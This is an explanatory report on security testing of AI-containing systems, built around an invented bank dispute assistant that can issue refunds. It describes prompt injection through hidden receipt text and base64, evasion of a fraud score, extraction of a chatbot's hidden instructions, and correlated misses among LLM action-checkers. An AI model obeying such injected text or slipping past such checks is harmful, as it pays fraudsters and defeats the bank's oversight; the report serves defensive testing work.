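# Adversarial security testing of software systems that contain machine-learning components

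## The system, the model inside it and the kinds of testing

Adversarial security testing means attacking software, with its owner's permission, to find out what a criminal or a dishonest user could do to it. Specialists have tested computers this way since the 1960s. The systems covered here also contain a newer kind of part, a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One such component may estimate how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. Another may read customers' messages and answer them or act on their requests.

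This work draws on two professions. Security testers come to it from networks and software. Model validators, who judge independently of the developers whether a model is fit for its use, come to it mostly from statistics. They have learned to ask how accurate a model's estimates are and whether that accuracy is getting worse. Those questions are still useful, but testers also need to ask how a thief could make the software pay out money.

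### The model and what surrounds it

People use the word "model" loosely, sometimes for a formula and sometimes for a whole product. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is more precise. It divides a model into an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into something a manager can use. The agencies added that models usually sit inside larger information systems, which carry the data in and the results out.

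Most of what an attacker can reach lies in the system around the model, such as the upload form, the database, the code that acts on a score and the clerk who approves exceptions. Testers call the model and everything around it, including permissions and people, the system under test. A fraud score can be accurate and the payout still wrong if a customer can edit the claimed amount after the model has scored the claim. Conversely, a rather poor model does little damage if the surrounding code tightly limits what its output can trigger.

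This report covers two kinds of learned component. The first is the predictive model, which takes a set of inputs and returns a score or a category, as in fraud detection and image recognition. A predictive model that returns a single number for each input, such as the probability that a borrower will default, is a point-estimate model. The same inputs normally produce the same number, which can eventually be compared with the outcome, in this case whether the borrower defaulted.

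A language model takes in text and generates new text one fragment at a time. Developers usually let it pick each fragment partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. There is seldom one right reply to check them against. Developers can also connect the model to tools, which are ordinary software functions such as "look up this account". The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding code carries it out. A system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools is called an agent. "Generative AI" is a broader term that also covers models that produce images or sound.

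### A bank's card-dispute assistant

Suppose a bank has automated part of its handling of disputed card payments. The bank is invented, but the design is an ordinary one. A dispute runs as follows:

1. A customer writes a message ("the hotel charged me twice for one night") and uploads receipts.
2. A language model reads the message and the receipts.
3. The software searches the bank's policy documents for relevant passages and adds them to what the language model reads. Engineers call this step retrieval.
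4. The language model calls a second model, a predictive one, which returns a fraud score: a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent.
5. The language model answers the customer. It may refund up to $200 alone, through a refund tool. Larger refunds go to a person, who reads the case and decides.

The assistant contains two learned components, one of each kind, and a good deal of conventional software. The text that reaches the language model comes from sources that deserve very different amounts of trust. The bank wrote the policy passages, but the customer wrote the message and may have altered or invented the receipts.

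The $200 limit is a strong protection in any single dispute, but it doesn't cap the total refunded across disputes. Someone who found a reliable way to win undeserved $200 refunds could repeat it in 500 disputes and collect $100,000 before any case reached a person, unless another control detected the pattern.

### What model validation examines

Banks have validated their models for decades, and any bank running such an assistant would already have staff who do it. The current American reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on April 17, 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they do not treat it as enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from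 it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from badly managed models.

SR 26-2 defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The assistant's fraud score fits that definition and is a convenient example for showing what validators do.

The agencies start with conceptual soundness, a review of how the developers built the model, covering their assumptions, choice of variables, data selection and tests during development. If the bank had built its score to judge payments at shop tills and later reused it on dispute claims, a validator should object at this stage, because the agencies warn that even a sound model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it. When a model's inner theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept substitutes, such as comparison with other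 models.

Outcomes analysis then compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model scored 1,000 claims at about 0.05 and its scores are accurate probabilities of fraud, around 50 of those claims will turn out to be fraudulent. If investigators find 120, the model is underestimating fraud in that range. Back-testing is a stricter form of this analysis, in which validators use data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

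Ongoing monitoring repeats this kind of check as products, customers and markets change. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. Under the 2026 text, the frequency depends on the model and its use, and the agencies want more rigour for models that matter more to the business. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended that validators feed models extreme input values to find where they become unreliable. This is a kind of stress test, but it does not simulate an opponent who chooses the inputs.

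All of this involves what bankers call effective challenge, which is critical review by people who know enough to find the faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get the model or its use changed. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a validator does not provide effective challenge if nobody acts on the objections, however good they are.

SR 26-2 covers only one of the several components of the dispute assistant that decide whether money leaves the bank. That component is the fraud score, which is a non-generative model. The language model is not covered because the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote, on the ground that both are new and changing quickly. The $200 rule is not covered either, because deterministic software with no statistical or economic theory behind it falls outside the guidance's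 definition of a model. The agencies left each bank to settle the controls for whatever the guidance omits through its own risk management, and did not mean that banks could ignore those components. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also announced the agencies' plans to ask for information on how banks use AI. Since November, OCC examiners have had a separate framework to work from, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

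### Scanning, penetration testing and red teaming

Security testers' established methods differ mainly in how closely they imitate a real attack. Vulnerability scanning is the least like a real attack. A program checks a system's computers and services against a list of known weaknesses, such as an outdated software library or an administrator's page with no password. Daniel Farmer and Wietse Venema released an early scanner, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), in 1995, according to a timeline from the security company Trustwave.

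Systems with learned components have more to scan. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, recommend starting with an inventory of every dataset, model version, library and interface. For the dispute assistant, that inventory would include the fraud model's training data and the store of policy documents, and the tester would then check, for instance, who has permission to change them. A scan takes little enough effort to repeat often, but it does not show whether an attacker could combine two minor weaknesses, or how much harm would follow.

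A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system and document the weaknesses that made the break-in possible. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes scanning, which identifies possible vulnerabilities, from penetration testing, which confirms that they are real.

The method grew out of time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the method to the 1960s, when RAND Corporation researchers tried to get round the controls of early time-sharing systems for the US government. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference that designers had to regard users' programs as hostile. That assumption still separates security work from most other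 testing. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson reported to the US Air Force that "tiger teams" of authorised intruders had succeeded every time they tried.

Penetration testers usually agree on a narrow target and work on a copy of the system, so that a successful attack harms nobody. Results are harder to judge for learned components, because a break-in either succeeds or fails, while an attack on a model may only make it perform worse. Harguess and Ward give the example of altered images that cut an object detector's accuracy from 90% to 40%. That drop would be disastrous in some uses and a nuisance in others, so the tester has to know how the detector will be used to judge how serious it is.

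Red teaming is the kind of testing that most closely resembles a real attack. An authorised team imitates a particular adversary and pursues a goal by any route within agreed limits, often without warning the people who defend the system. The name comes from American military simulations of the early 1960s, in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. A red team testing the dispute assistant might have the goal of collecting $5,000 for purchases that never took place. It could forge receipts, open several accounts or, if the rules allowed, bypass the software and telephone the disputes department, as a real fraudster would.

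People who work on language models often use "red teaming" more loosely, to mean any attempt to make a model misbehave, even an afternoon of typing hostile messages into a chat window. Such work can be useful, but a bank that has paid for it has not necessarily had anyone try to steal from it. A reader of a "red team report" should therefore look first for a stated adversary and goal.

### How OWASP divides the work

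Another way to sort tests is by what the tester examines. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, proposes three categories in *AI security testing*, and the dispute assistant needs tests from all three.

Conventional security testing treats the assistant like any other web application. Testers check whether one customer can open another customer's dispute by changing a number in the page's address, and whether the refund tool rejects a $250 request sent to it directly, without passing through the language model. OWASP recommends the second kind of test because someone may get the model to ignore a refund limit, and if that limit exists only in the model's instructions, nothing else will block the request.

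Model performance validation is the kind of testing that bank validators will recognise. The tester runs a model on examples with known answers and checks the results against a standard agreed beforehand. It is normally used to catch errors and gradual decline. OWASP also gives it a security purpose, because an unexplained change in results can be a sign of poisoning, which is tampering with the training data or the model itself.

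The remaining part, AI security testing, simulates attacks on the learned components. The tester would attempt evasion of the fraud score by writing a false claim designed to receive a low score. The main attack on the language model is prompt injection, which uses text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer can type such text into the message. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in content that the system reads while doing its work. A receipt is an obvious place for it, perhaps in small grey print under the total.

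The division helps in assigning work to people with different skills, but it is less reliable for describing attacks, because one attack can involve every part. For example, the grey print on the receipt might make the language model pass the wrong merchant and date to the fraud score. The fraud score then returns a low number, which is correct for those inputs, so validation finds no fault. The refund tool receives a properly formed request for $180 from a component that has permission to make one, so a conventional test finds no fault either. A tester who examined only the language model might notice an odd detail in one of its requests but see no harm in it. Testing the whole assistant, from the uploaded receipt to the payment, reveals the loss, which is why OWASP advises testers to combine attacks on the model with conventional testing of the application around it.

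## How attacking a system differs from stress-testing a model

A validator and a security tester could each spend a week on the dispute assistant and correctly report very different losses. The validator would estimate what the bank loses on the claims it normally receives, and perhaps what it would lose in a bad year, while the tester would look for the claim that would earn a thief the most. Most of the other differences between the two jobs follow from this difference in goals.

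### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write *x* for one dispute as the assistant receives it: the message, the amount, the merchant and the receipts. Let *p(x)* be the share of disputes that look like *x*, and *L(x)* the amount the bank loses on such a dispute. Then

> average loss per dispute = Σ *p(x)* · *L(x)*

where the sum runs over every kind of dispute. A stress test typically changes *p*, for instance by making fraud more common, or moves some inputs to severe values, and then recalculates. A kind of dispute that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the total, however badly the model handles it.

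Attackers do not draw their claims from *p*. Someone whose claim the bank would refuse looks for a version that it will pay, so the tester wants the largest loss among the versions that person can afford to produce:

> worst-case loss = max *L(x′)*, over all *x′* in *F(x)* with *c(x, x′)* ≤ *B*

Here *x* is the original claim and *x′* an altered one. *F(x)* is the set of alterations that are possible at all, *c(x, x′)* is what an alteration costs the attacker, and *B* is the attacker's budget. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, formulated the problem this way for tabular data, meaning records with named fields such as amount and device. They maximised the classifier's error, whereas a tester of a whole system maximises the bank's loss.

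Earlier research on fooling image classifiers mostly required changes too small for a person to notice. That requirement makes little sense for a payment record. Kireev and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether switching a phone from Android to iPhone is a "small" change, and a fraudster has no reason to care. What matters to the fraudster is the cost of the switch and the potential gain, since a $2,000 transaction justifies more effort than a $200 one. Kireev and colleagues call the gain minus the cost the attacker's utility.

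The experiments used a public dataset of about 600,000 card transactions and let the attacker change only the card type, the email domain and the device type. Averaged over three types of model, a budget of $10 per transaction was enough to reverse the decision on 45% of the transactions that the model had classified correctly, and unlimited spending raised the figure to 68%. The attack worked on nearly every transaction against a neural network, but a simple model that was right only 62% of the time was much harder to fool. Accuracy on past data is evidently a poor guide to resistance. The attacker could query the model freely and read its score, which most banks would not allow, so the percentages are probably too high for systems that keep the score hidden.

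The set *F(x)* deserves as much attention as the budget. A customer can type any merchant name into a message but cannot change the date on which the bank opened the account. Many published robustness tests ignore such limits. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks are stylised and leave out much of what shapes real borrower fraud, including feasibility, incentives and the lender's checks. *FraudBench* (2026) points out that an attack on a fraud detector succeeds only if it flips the prediction and the altered record could exist. A validator who receives a robustness score should ask to see a few of the altered records.

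### The fraud score in numbers

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 disputes a month, of which 300 are fraudulent. The fraud model misses 10% of those, and each miss costs $150. A stress test triples the number of fraudulent claims. Finally, an attacker finds a pattern that the model misses 90% of the time, such as a certain type of merchant combined with certain wording, and files 1,000 claims of $200 each.

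| Case | Fraudulent claims | Share missed | Loss per miss | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 300 | 10% | $150 | $4,500 |
| Stress test | 900 | 10% | $150 | $13,500 |
| Attack (on top of ordinary fraud) | 1,000 | 90% | $200 | $180,000 |

With only 1,000 claims, the attack costs the bank $180,000, 40 times as much as ordinary fraud. To reach that loss by raising the fraud rate alone, a stress tester would have to assume 12,000 fraudulent disputes a month. No sensible committee would approve that scenario, because the bank receives fewer disputes than that in total.

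A model that misses 10% of fraud overall can easily miss 90% of the frauds that fit a particular pattern. Suppose 10 of the month's 300 frauds fit the pattern and the model missed 9 of them. If it also missed 21 of the other 290, or about 7%, the total would still be 30. A validator looking only at the overall rate would see nothing wrong, and one who broke the results down by merchant type might dismiss ten cases as too few to judge.

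The $180,000 figure does not account for how likely anyone is to find the pattern, so it is not a forecast, and the bank still needs the average figure to budget for fraud. The $180,000 loss also depends on the rest of the system. If another control froze similar claims after the first 50, the expected loss would be 45 × $200, or $9,000, which is less than in the stress test, even though the fraud model would be just as weak.

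### Harm and the cost of causing it

Validators usually measure how far an estimate is from the truth. That distance can be irrelevant to a tester, who needs to know whether an attacker can change the system's decision. If the bank refuses an automatic refund when the fraud score is 0.30 or more, an attacker who lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.35 gets nothing, while one who lowers a score from 0.31 to 0.29 collects $200.

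In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. A credit model produces a number, and a wrong number leads to a loss only after some time and usually some review. An agent's output is an action that takes effect directly. They therefore judge severity by how far the damage spreads and how much of it can be undone, and include both in their measure of expected harm. On that view, a mistaken refund that the bank can reverse the next morning is much less severe than a payment it cannot recall.

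Stress testers and security testers also choose scenarios differently. Stress testers want scenarios that are severe but plausible, and they usually judge plausibility statistically. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026), for example, ties it to the conditions under which a large loss is most likely to occur. This approach works for interest rates and unemployment, which nobody sets in order to hurt a particular bank, but it fails for customer messages, because an attacker can choose the wording. Even if a phrase has appeared in only one dispute in a million, anyone who knows it can send it repeatedly.

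Nagaraj and Lee replace statistical implausibility with the cost to the attacker, which includes effort, skill and the risk of detection. The attacker looks for the largest harm net of that cost, and the defender prepares for whatever the attacker would then choose. The most damaging attack need not be the one to test for first. Bribing a clerk in the disputes department might bring in $400,000 but cost $350,000 once the risk of prison is included, a net gain of $50,000. If each of the 1,000 pattern claims costs $30 for a forged receipt and a share of a stolen account, the fraudster spends $30,000 to collect $180,000 and keeps $150,000. The bank should therefore test for the claims before the bribe. The expected payout per claim is 90% of $200, so any control that raises the cost of a claim above $180 removes the profit.

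Nagaraj and Lee simulated attacks on a set of controls. Pushing moderately on several weaknesses at once raised every kind of harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its permitted level, while none of the harder pushes they tried on a single weakness breached all the limits. The simulation used invented parameters, so the result illustrates the argument but does not measure any real bank.

Attackers' costs are hard to estimate, and Nagaraj and Lee list calibrating them as an open problem. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound. A bank that can withstand an attacker who pays $10 for a forged receipt can also withstand one who pays $40. The danger is assuming that an attack is expensive when somebody has already found a cheap way to do it.

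### An opponent who reacts

Fraudsters study the bank's refund rules, whereas the course of a recession does not depend on them. If the bank starts refusing the pattern in the example, fraudsters can change the merchant, lower the amount to $190 or space the claims out. Testers call an attack adaptive when someone designs or revises it with knowledge of the defence it faces.

This makes historical data less useful. Past fraud consists largely of attacks that suited the controls of the time, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that future attacks are not limited to what past attackers did. A defence can also fail against an attacker with more money than its designers assumed. Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist attackers with a given budget. The training worked when the assumed budget was right, but when they assumed $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker made a large profit.

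*Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, by the security company NVISO, gives the example of a language-model chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team tested it against a collection of known tricks before releasing it, but two days after the release a user extracted the instructions with a variation that was not in the collection. Because attackers can vary their tricks, a tester needs time to try something, see how the system responds and try again, which a fixed set of test cases does not allow. A retest after a fix should also include variations, because repeating only the original attack shows only that this attack is now blocked.

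### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often say that systems with learned components are hard to test because they are probabilistic. The word covers two unrelated properties.

The fraud score expresses uncertainty about the world, but its calculation involves no chance, so the same input always gets the same score. A tester or thief who finds an input that gets a low score can reuse it and expect the same result.

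The language model is probabilistic in the sense that its output varies from run to run. This variation has several causes, and an attacker can influence some of them:

- **Sampling.** The random choice of each text fragment follows probabilities that the model supplies. If "approved" has a probability of 0.7 and "declined" 0.2, the choice will usually but not always be "approved".
- **Hidden state.** The assistant's reply may depend on earlier messages in the conversation or on stored notes about the customer, which a tester looking only at the latest message will not see.
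- **Retrieved content.** If someone edits a policy document on Tuesday, the assistant may answer Monday's question differently. An uploaded receipt can have the same effect, and the customer controls the receipt.
- **Supplier updates.** A bank that rents its language model may find that the supplier has replaced it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one model by name and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches of requests. In 36 of those batches the only trace was a field that Yang had taken care to record on every call.

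Testers can make test runs easier to repeat by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random process, or by setting the "temperature" to zero so that the software takes the most probable fragment each time. NVISO recommends this but cautions that a perfectly repeatable model can still break its rules. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that the same prompt and settings may produce different output in the development and production environments, and suggest that validators compare the two.

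This can affect the fraud score to some extent too. If one of its inputs is the number of disputes a customer has filed in the past month, the tenth copy of a claim may score higher than the first, because the attacker's earlier claims have raised that number even though the formula is the same.

Statisticians tend to treat variation between runs as noise and average over it, but an attacker may need only one favourable reply, and can resubmit a claim until the system gives one. Testers therefore learn little from a single failed attempt, so the number of repeats is part of the test's design.

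### Why component results do not multiply

Banks seldom rely on one control. Suppose a bank's dispute assistant has a filter that screens uploaded receipts for hidden instructions, followed by a reviewer who checks the refund request. Separate tests show that the filter misses 10% of malicious receipts and the reviewer misses 20%. The combined miss rate is 2% only if the reviewer also misses 20% of the malicious receipts that get past the filter.

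Take 1,000 malicious receipts. The filter stops 900 and passes 100. If the reviewer misses 20% of that 100, then 20 receipts succeed, which is indeed 2%. But the reviewer's 20% came from a test on a general mix of receipts, and the 100 survivors are not a general mix. They may be the most skilful forgeries. Across all 1,000 receipts the reviewer would miss 200, and those 200 could include every one the filter passed, in which case all 100 succeed and the rate is 10%. The correct calculation is

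> share that gets through = share the filter misses × share of *those* that the reviewer also misses

and the last quantity can lie anywhere from 0 to 100% in this example. Testing the controls separately cannot reveal it. The tester has to send the same attacks through both.

Yang tested controls that check an agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model used as a checker missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. The same calculation gives 1.1% for two language models that each missed 10.5%, but together they missed 5.2%.

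*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Buying the second checker from another supplier may still not help much. Yang tried a model from a different company, and its misses overlapped with those of the other models about as much as theirs overlapped with one another. Part of the overlap may come from actions that are hard for any model to judge, but Yang could not determine how much. On this evidence, a plain rule complements a language model better than a second language model does, even when the rule looks weaker by itself.

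Nobody in Yang's experiment was adapting to the controls, so these rates don't measure how well the controls would stop a determined attacker. Seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the model, and an attacker who learned which seven would use only those.

A successful attack can also worsen several factors at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single attack made a harmful action more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure in the simulation was $1,775. Both figures depend on the inputs they chose, but multiplying averages underestimates the loss whenever one cause raises all the factors.

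### Testing the model and testing the system

If component results don't combine in a simple way, testers need to test the components together. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that too few people do this and that current practice concentrates heavily on the model. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, from macro-level red teaming, which covers the whole system throughout its life.

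Their macro level has seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Some come well before there is anything to attack. At inception, a red team for the dispute assistant could ask whether the language model needs access to the refund tool, or whether it could draft a recommendation for conventional software to check. At retirement, the team could ask who still holds the stored conversations and whether any backup copies remain. Majumdar and colleagues also want findings about the model and findings about the system to inform each other. If the model proves easy to mislead through receipts, the system's designers should reconsider what a receipt can trigger. If the designers then add a tool that changes a customer's address, the people testing the model have a new goal to attempt.

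Joseph Lucas, writing from a practitioner's perspective in *FAFO*, similarly argues that measurements of a model give no assurance about the finished product, because the other components can reduce or magnify its faults and developers will keep swapping the model. Both pieces present arguments rather than survey data, so they do not establish how much testing covers only the model. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from conventional security may not transfer fully to systems whose output varies. The case for testing at the system level does not depend on either point, because only system-level testing would reveal the overlap that Yang measured.

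The Wells Fargo group's proposal shows how far a bank can get from the validation side. Bhattacharyya and colleagues extended the 2011 supervisory guidance, then in force, to language models, keeping its division into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Under outcomes analysis they added several tests:

- Validators alter the input without changing its meaning, for instance with synonyms or misspellings, and check that the output stays much the same.
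- They group inputs by subject or style and look for groups in which the model performs badly.
- They check the output for invented facts, which the field calls hallucination, and for offensive language.

The search for weak groups comes closest to an attack. It might well find the pattern in the fraud example if enough past claims fit that pattern. The synonym test is less like an attack. It shows whether the model still works when customers word their messages differently, whereas a fraudster changes the meaning of a message as well as its wording.

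Bhattacharyya and colleagues call for extensive testing against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety restrictions, and they mention adversarial attack as a high risk. But they list cyber-security under "non-model" risks, alongside staffing and technology. That is a defensible way to divide up a large bank's work, though it could leave a gap in testing the dispute assistant. If a receipt causes the language model to call the refund tool, both the model and its security have failed, and each department may assume that the other has tested for this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend keeping the model's output out of automated workflows, so that trained staff review it before any decision. The assistant does not have that protection, because it refunds up to $200 by itself.

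### Reverse stress tests and sensitivity analysis

Bank risk managers may reply that they already search for failures before they appear in the data. They have two established methods for this, and both partly resemble an attack.

In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes an input and observes how the output responds. Attackers do the same when they probe a fraud score, but analysts usually change one input at a time, which can miss what attackers find. Suppose a claim scores 0.80. Changing the merchant lowers the score to 0.70 and changing the device lowers it to 0.72, so neither seems to matter much. Changing both might lower it to 0.20, well under the cutoff. Some analysts do vary inputs in combination, but they would still have to exclude inputs that outsiders cannot change, such as the age of the account, even if those inputs strongly affect the score.

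A reverse stress test is even closer to an attack, because the analyst begins with a failure and works backwards to a scenario that would produce it. The largest recent example is ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, from 2026. The supervisor told 110 banks to assume that their core capital ratio had fallen by at least three percentage points, and each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause the fall. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East. A red team trying to steal $5,000 from the dispute assistant also starts with the bad outcome and looks for a way to cause it.

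Searching for an attack and searching for a stress scenario can be almost identical mathematically. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) looks for the most probable scenario that takes a bank's capital below a set limit. An attacker looks for the action that takes the least effort to push the loss above a set amount. Replacing the effort of each action with the negative logarithm of its probability turns the attacker's problem into the bank's. Risk managers who know how to solve one problem therefore already know much of what they need to solve the other.

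Security testers cannot use historical data to rank attacks the way reverse stress tests use it to rank scenarios. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) looks for the market shocks most consistent with both the loss and the historical relationships between the variables. ECB Banking Supervision was less strict, asking each bank for the scenario most relevant to it rather than the most likely one, but it also measured the severity of the shocks against history. When a bank needed statistically implausible shocks to reach the loss, the supervisor took this as a sign that the bank either carried little risk or had models that responded too weakly. An attack far outside past experience supports no such inference, because it may be a sentence that nobody has thought of typing.

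The economy does not target a particular bank's weak point, although it can respond to what banks do. ECB Banking Supervision observed that many banks planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if all the banks acted at the same time. Nobody designs that reaction to defeat the banks' plans.

The two practices also differ in the evidence they produce. Reverse stress testers search inside a model of the bank, so they can find only failures that the model can represent. A model of dispute losses probably has no variable for grey print on a receipt, or for a refund tool that accepts requests from the wrong program. Several banks included cyberattacks in their scenarios, but they only had to assume that the attackers had got in and work out the damage, whereas a security tester has to get in. Testing the false claim on a faithful copy of the dispute assistant shows whether it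 produces a refund, and if it does, the bank has a record of each step that allowed it.

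## Setting the scope and writing the threat model

The bank and its testers have to agree on what the testers are looking for and what they may access before anyone sends a false claim to a copy of the dispute assistant. The scope lists the components, routes and methods that the test covers, so even a careful test can miss the refund tool if nobody listed it. The threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know, what they can access or change, and what resources an attack would take.

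Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* summarises the questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team working on, what could go wrong, what should the team do about it, and was the result good enough? The team answers the first question when it sets the scope and the second when it writes the threat model.

### Start from the losses the owner cannot accept

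Microsoft's AI red team starts from a possible harm and works back to the attacks that could cause it, instead of trying every attack on a list of known ones. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes the findings more likely to matter outside the test. NVIDIA's red team also begins with the risks that the company wants to remove.

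Testers cannot know which losses a bank would tolerate, so the owner of the assistant has to name them, preferably with a figure attached. The head of disputes might write down four:

- One scheme collects $5,000 or more in undeserved refunds before a person reads any of the cases.
- A customer sees another customer's dispute.
- The assistant turns down a valid dispute because of something the merchant wrote.
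- Customers cannot file disputes for more than four hours.

The tester then works backwards from each. At $200 a claim, $5,000 is 25 refunds. The money leaves through the refund tool, so the tester asks what can make that tool pay. The language model can, if it accepts the claim and the fraud score is below 0.30. The score depends partly on the merchant and the date, which the language model copies from the receipt, and the customer supplies the receipt. Following every branch until it ends at something a person can touch gives several paths:

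1. Put text in the message or receipt that persuades the language model to approve the claim.
2. Write a claim that gets a low fraud score.
3. Split one large claim into several of less than $200.
4. Send a request straight to the refund tool, without the language model.
5. Change a policy document so that the assistant treats bad claims as valid.

Some attack paths are impossible because the system lacks a capability they depend on. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a jumble of letters and digits. Large language models can often read it and may follow instructions hidden in it, but a small model may not understand it, in which case testing this path wastes time. The tester should still record why the path was excluded, since the supplier may later substitute a larger model that can read base64.

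### Draw the components, boundaries and permissions

The next step is to draw a diagram with a box for each component and an arrow for each data flow. For agents, OWASP recommends listing every tool, data source and trust boundary, along with every route by which outside text gets in, including the output of the agent's own tools. NVIDIA also includes the stores of training data and any software that uses a model's output to make a decision. For the fraud score, that means including the investigators whose past verdicts were used to train the model.

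A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. Suppose the bank rents both the language model and a receipt reader, a tool that turns pictures of receipts into text. The main crossings are then as follows:

| Crossing | Who can influence what crosses | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Message to language model | Any customer | The reply and any tool request |
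| Receipt, through the reader, to language model | Customer, merchant or forger | The same, through text that a person might not notice |
| Policy store to language model | Staff with editing rights | Decisions on many disputes at once |
| Language model to fraud score | Whoever wrote the message or receipt | The score, through merchant, date and amount |
| Language model to refund tool | Whoever wrote the message or receipt | A payment of up to $200 |
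| Supplier to bank | The supplier's staff, or anyone who has broken in | The model or the reader, for every customer |

The trust boundary between the language model and the refund tool is easy to overlook because the bank controls the software on both sides. But once the model has read a forged receipt, its refund request is no more trustworthy than the receipt. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

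Permissions belong on the diagram too, and the tester should copy them from the software that enforces them. If the language model's instructions include a $200 limit but its credential, the digital key it presents to the refund tool, works for payments up to $10,000, the diagram should show $10,000. NIST published ten principles for agents' identities and permissions in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one of them is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.

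### Record every version

A test result applies to one arrangement of software. OWASP wants testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings that customers will meet, and nobody can check that afterwards without a record. For the dispute assistant, the record should cover:

- the exact version of the language model, and settings such as temperature
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the bank's developers give the language model
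- the index, which is the searchable copy of the policy documents, with the date when the bank last rebuilt it
- the fraud model and its 0.30 cutoff
- the receipt reader and refund tool, with the permissions of each

A name doesn't reliably identify a version of something that people can edit in place. Two system prompts may both have the filename "disputes-final" and differ only in the sentence that tells the model to ignore instructions in receipts. Developers can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and store it with the results. For the rented model, testers need to log the version that the supplier returns with every call, as Yang did.

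Companies do not always have such records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents stressed the importance of detailed lists of models, data sources, agents and outside dependencies, among other things. A tester who has to assemble the list from scratch learns something about how well the bank controls the assistant.

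### Get permission and set limits

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so testers need written authority from someone entitled to give it. The bank can authorise attacks on its own refund tool, but it cannot authorise attacks on the supplier's computers. Before the test, somebody should read the supplier's contract and ask the supplier about anything it leaves unclear:

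- May the bank send hostile prompts to the model, and in what volume?
- Will the supplier suspend an account that sends them? If the test shares an account with the live assistant, a suspension would cut off real customers.
- Whom must the bank tell if it finds a flaw in the supplier's product, and may it tell anyone else?
- Must the supplier warn the bank about incidents and new versions?

If the contract forbids some part of the test, the bank can negotiate, ask for the supplier's own test results or leave that part untested and say so.

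The same document should list the permitted targets, methods, accounts and dates. For the dispute assistant, it might allow forged receipts from invented merchants and forbid telephone calls to staff. The document also needs stopping rules that are clear enough to apply without debate. The team might stop if a real customer's data appears, if a payment leaves the test environment, or if an automated attacker contacts a computer that is not on the list of permitted targets. Someone at the bank with the power to switch off the affected systems has to be reachable when this happens.

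Misunderstandings about a test's limits happen. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company's co-founder, describes evaluations in which the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

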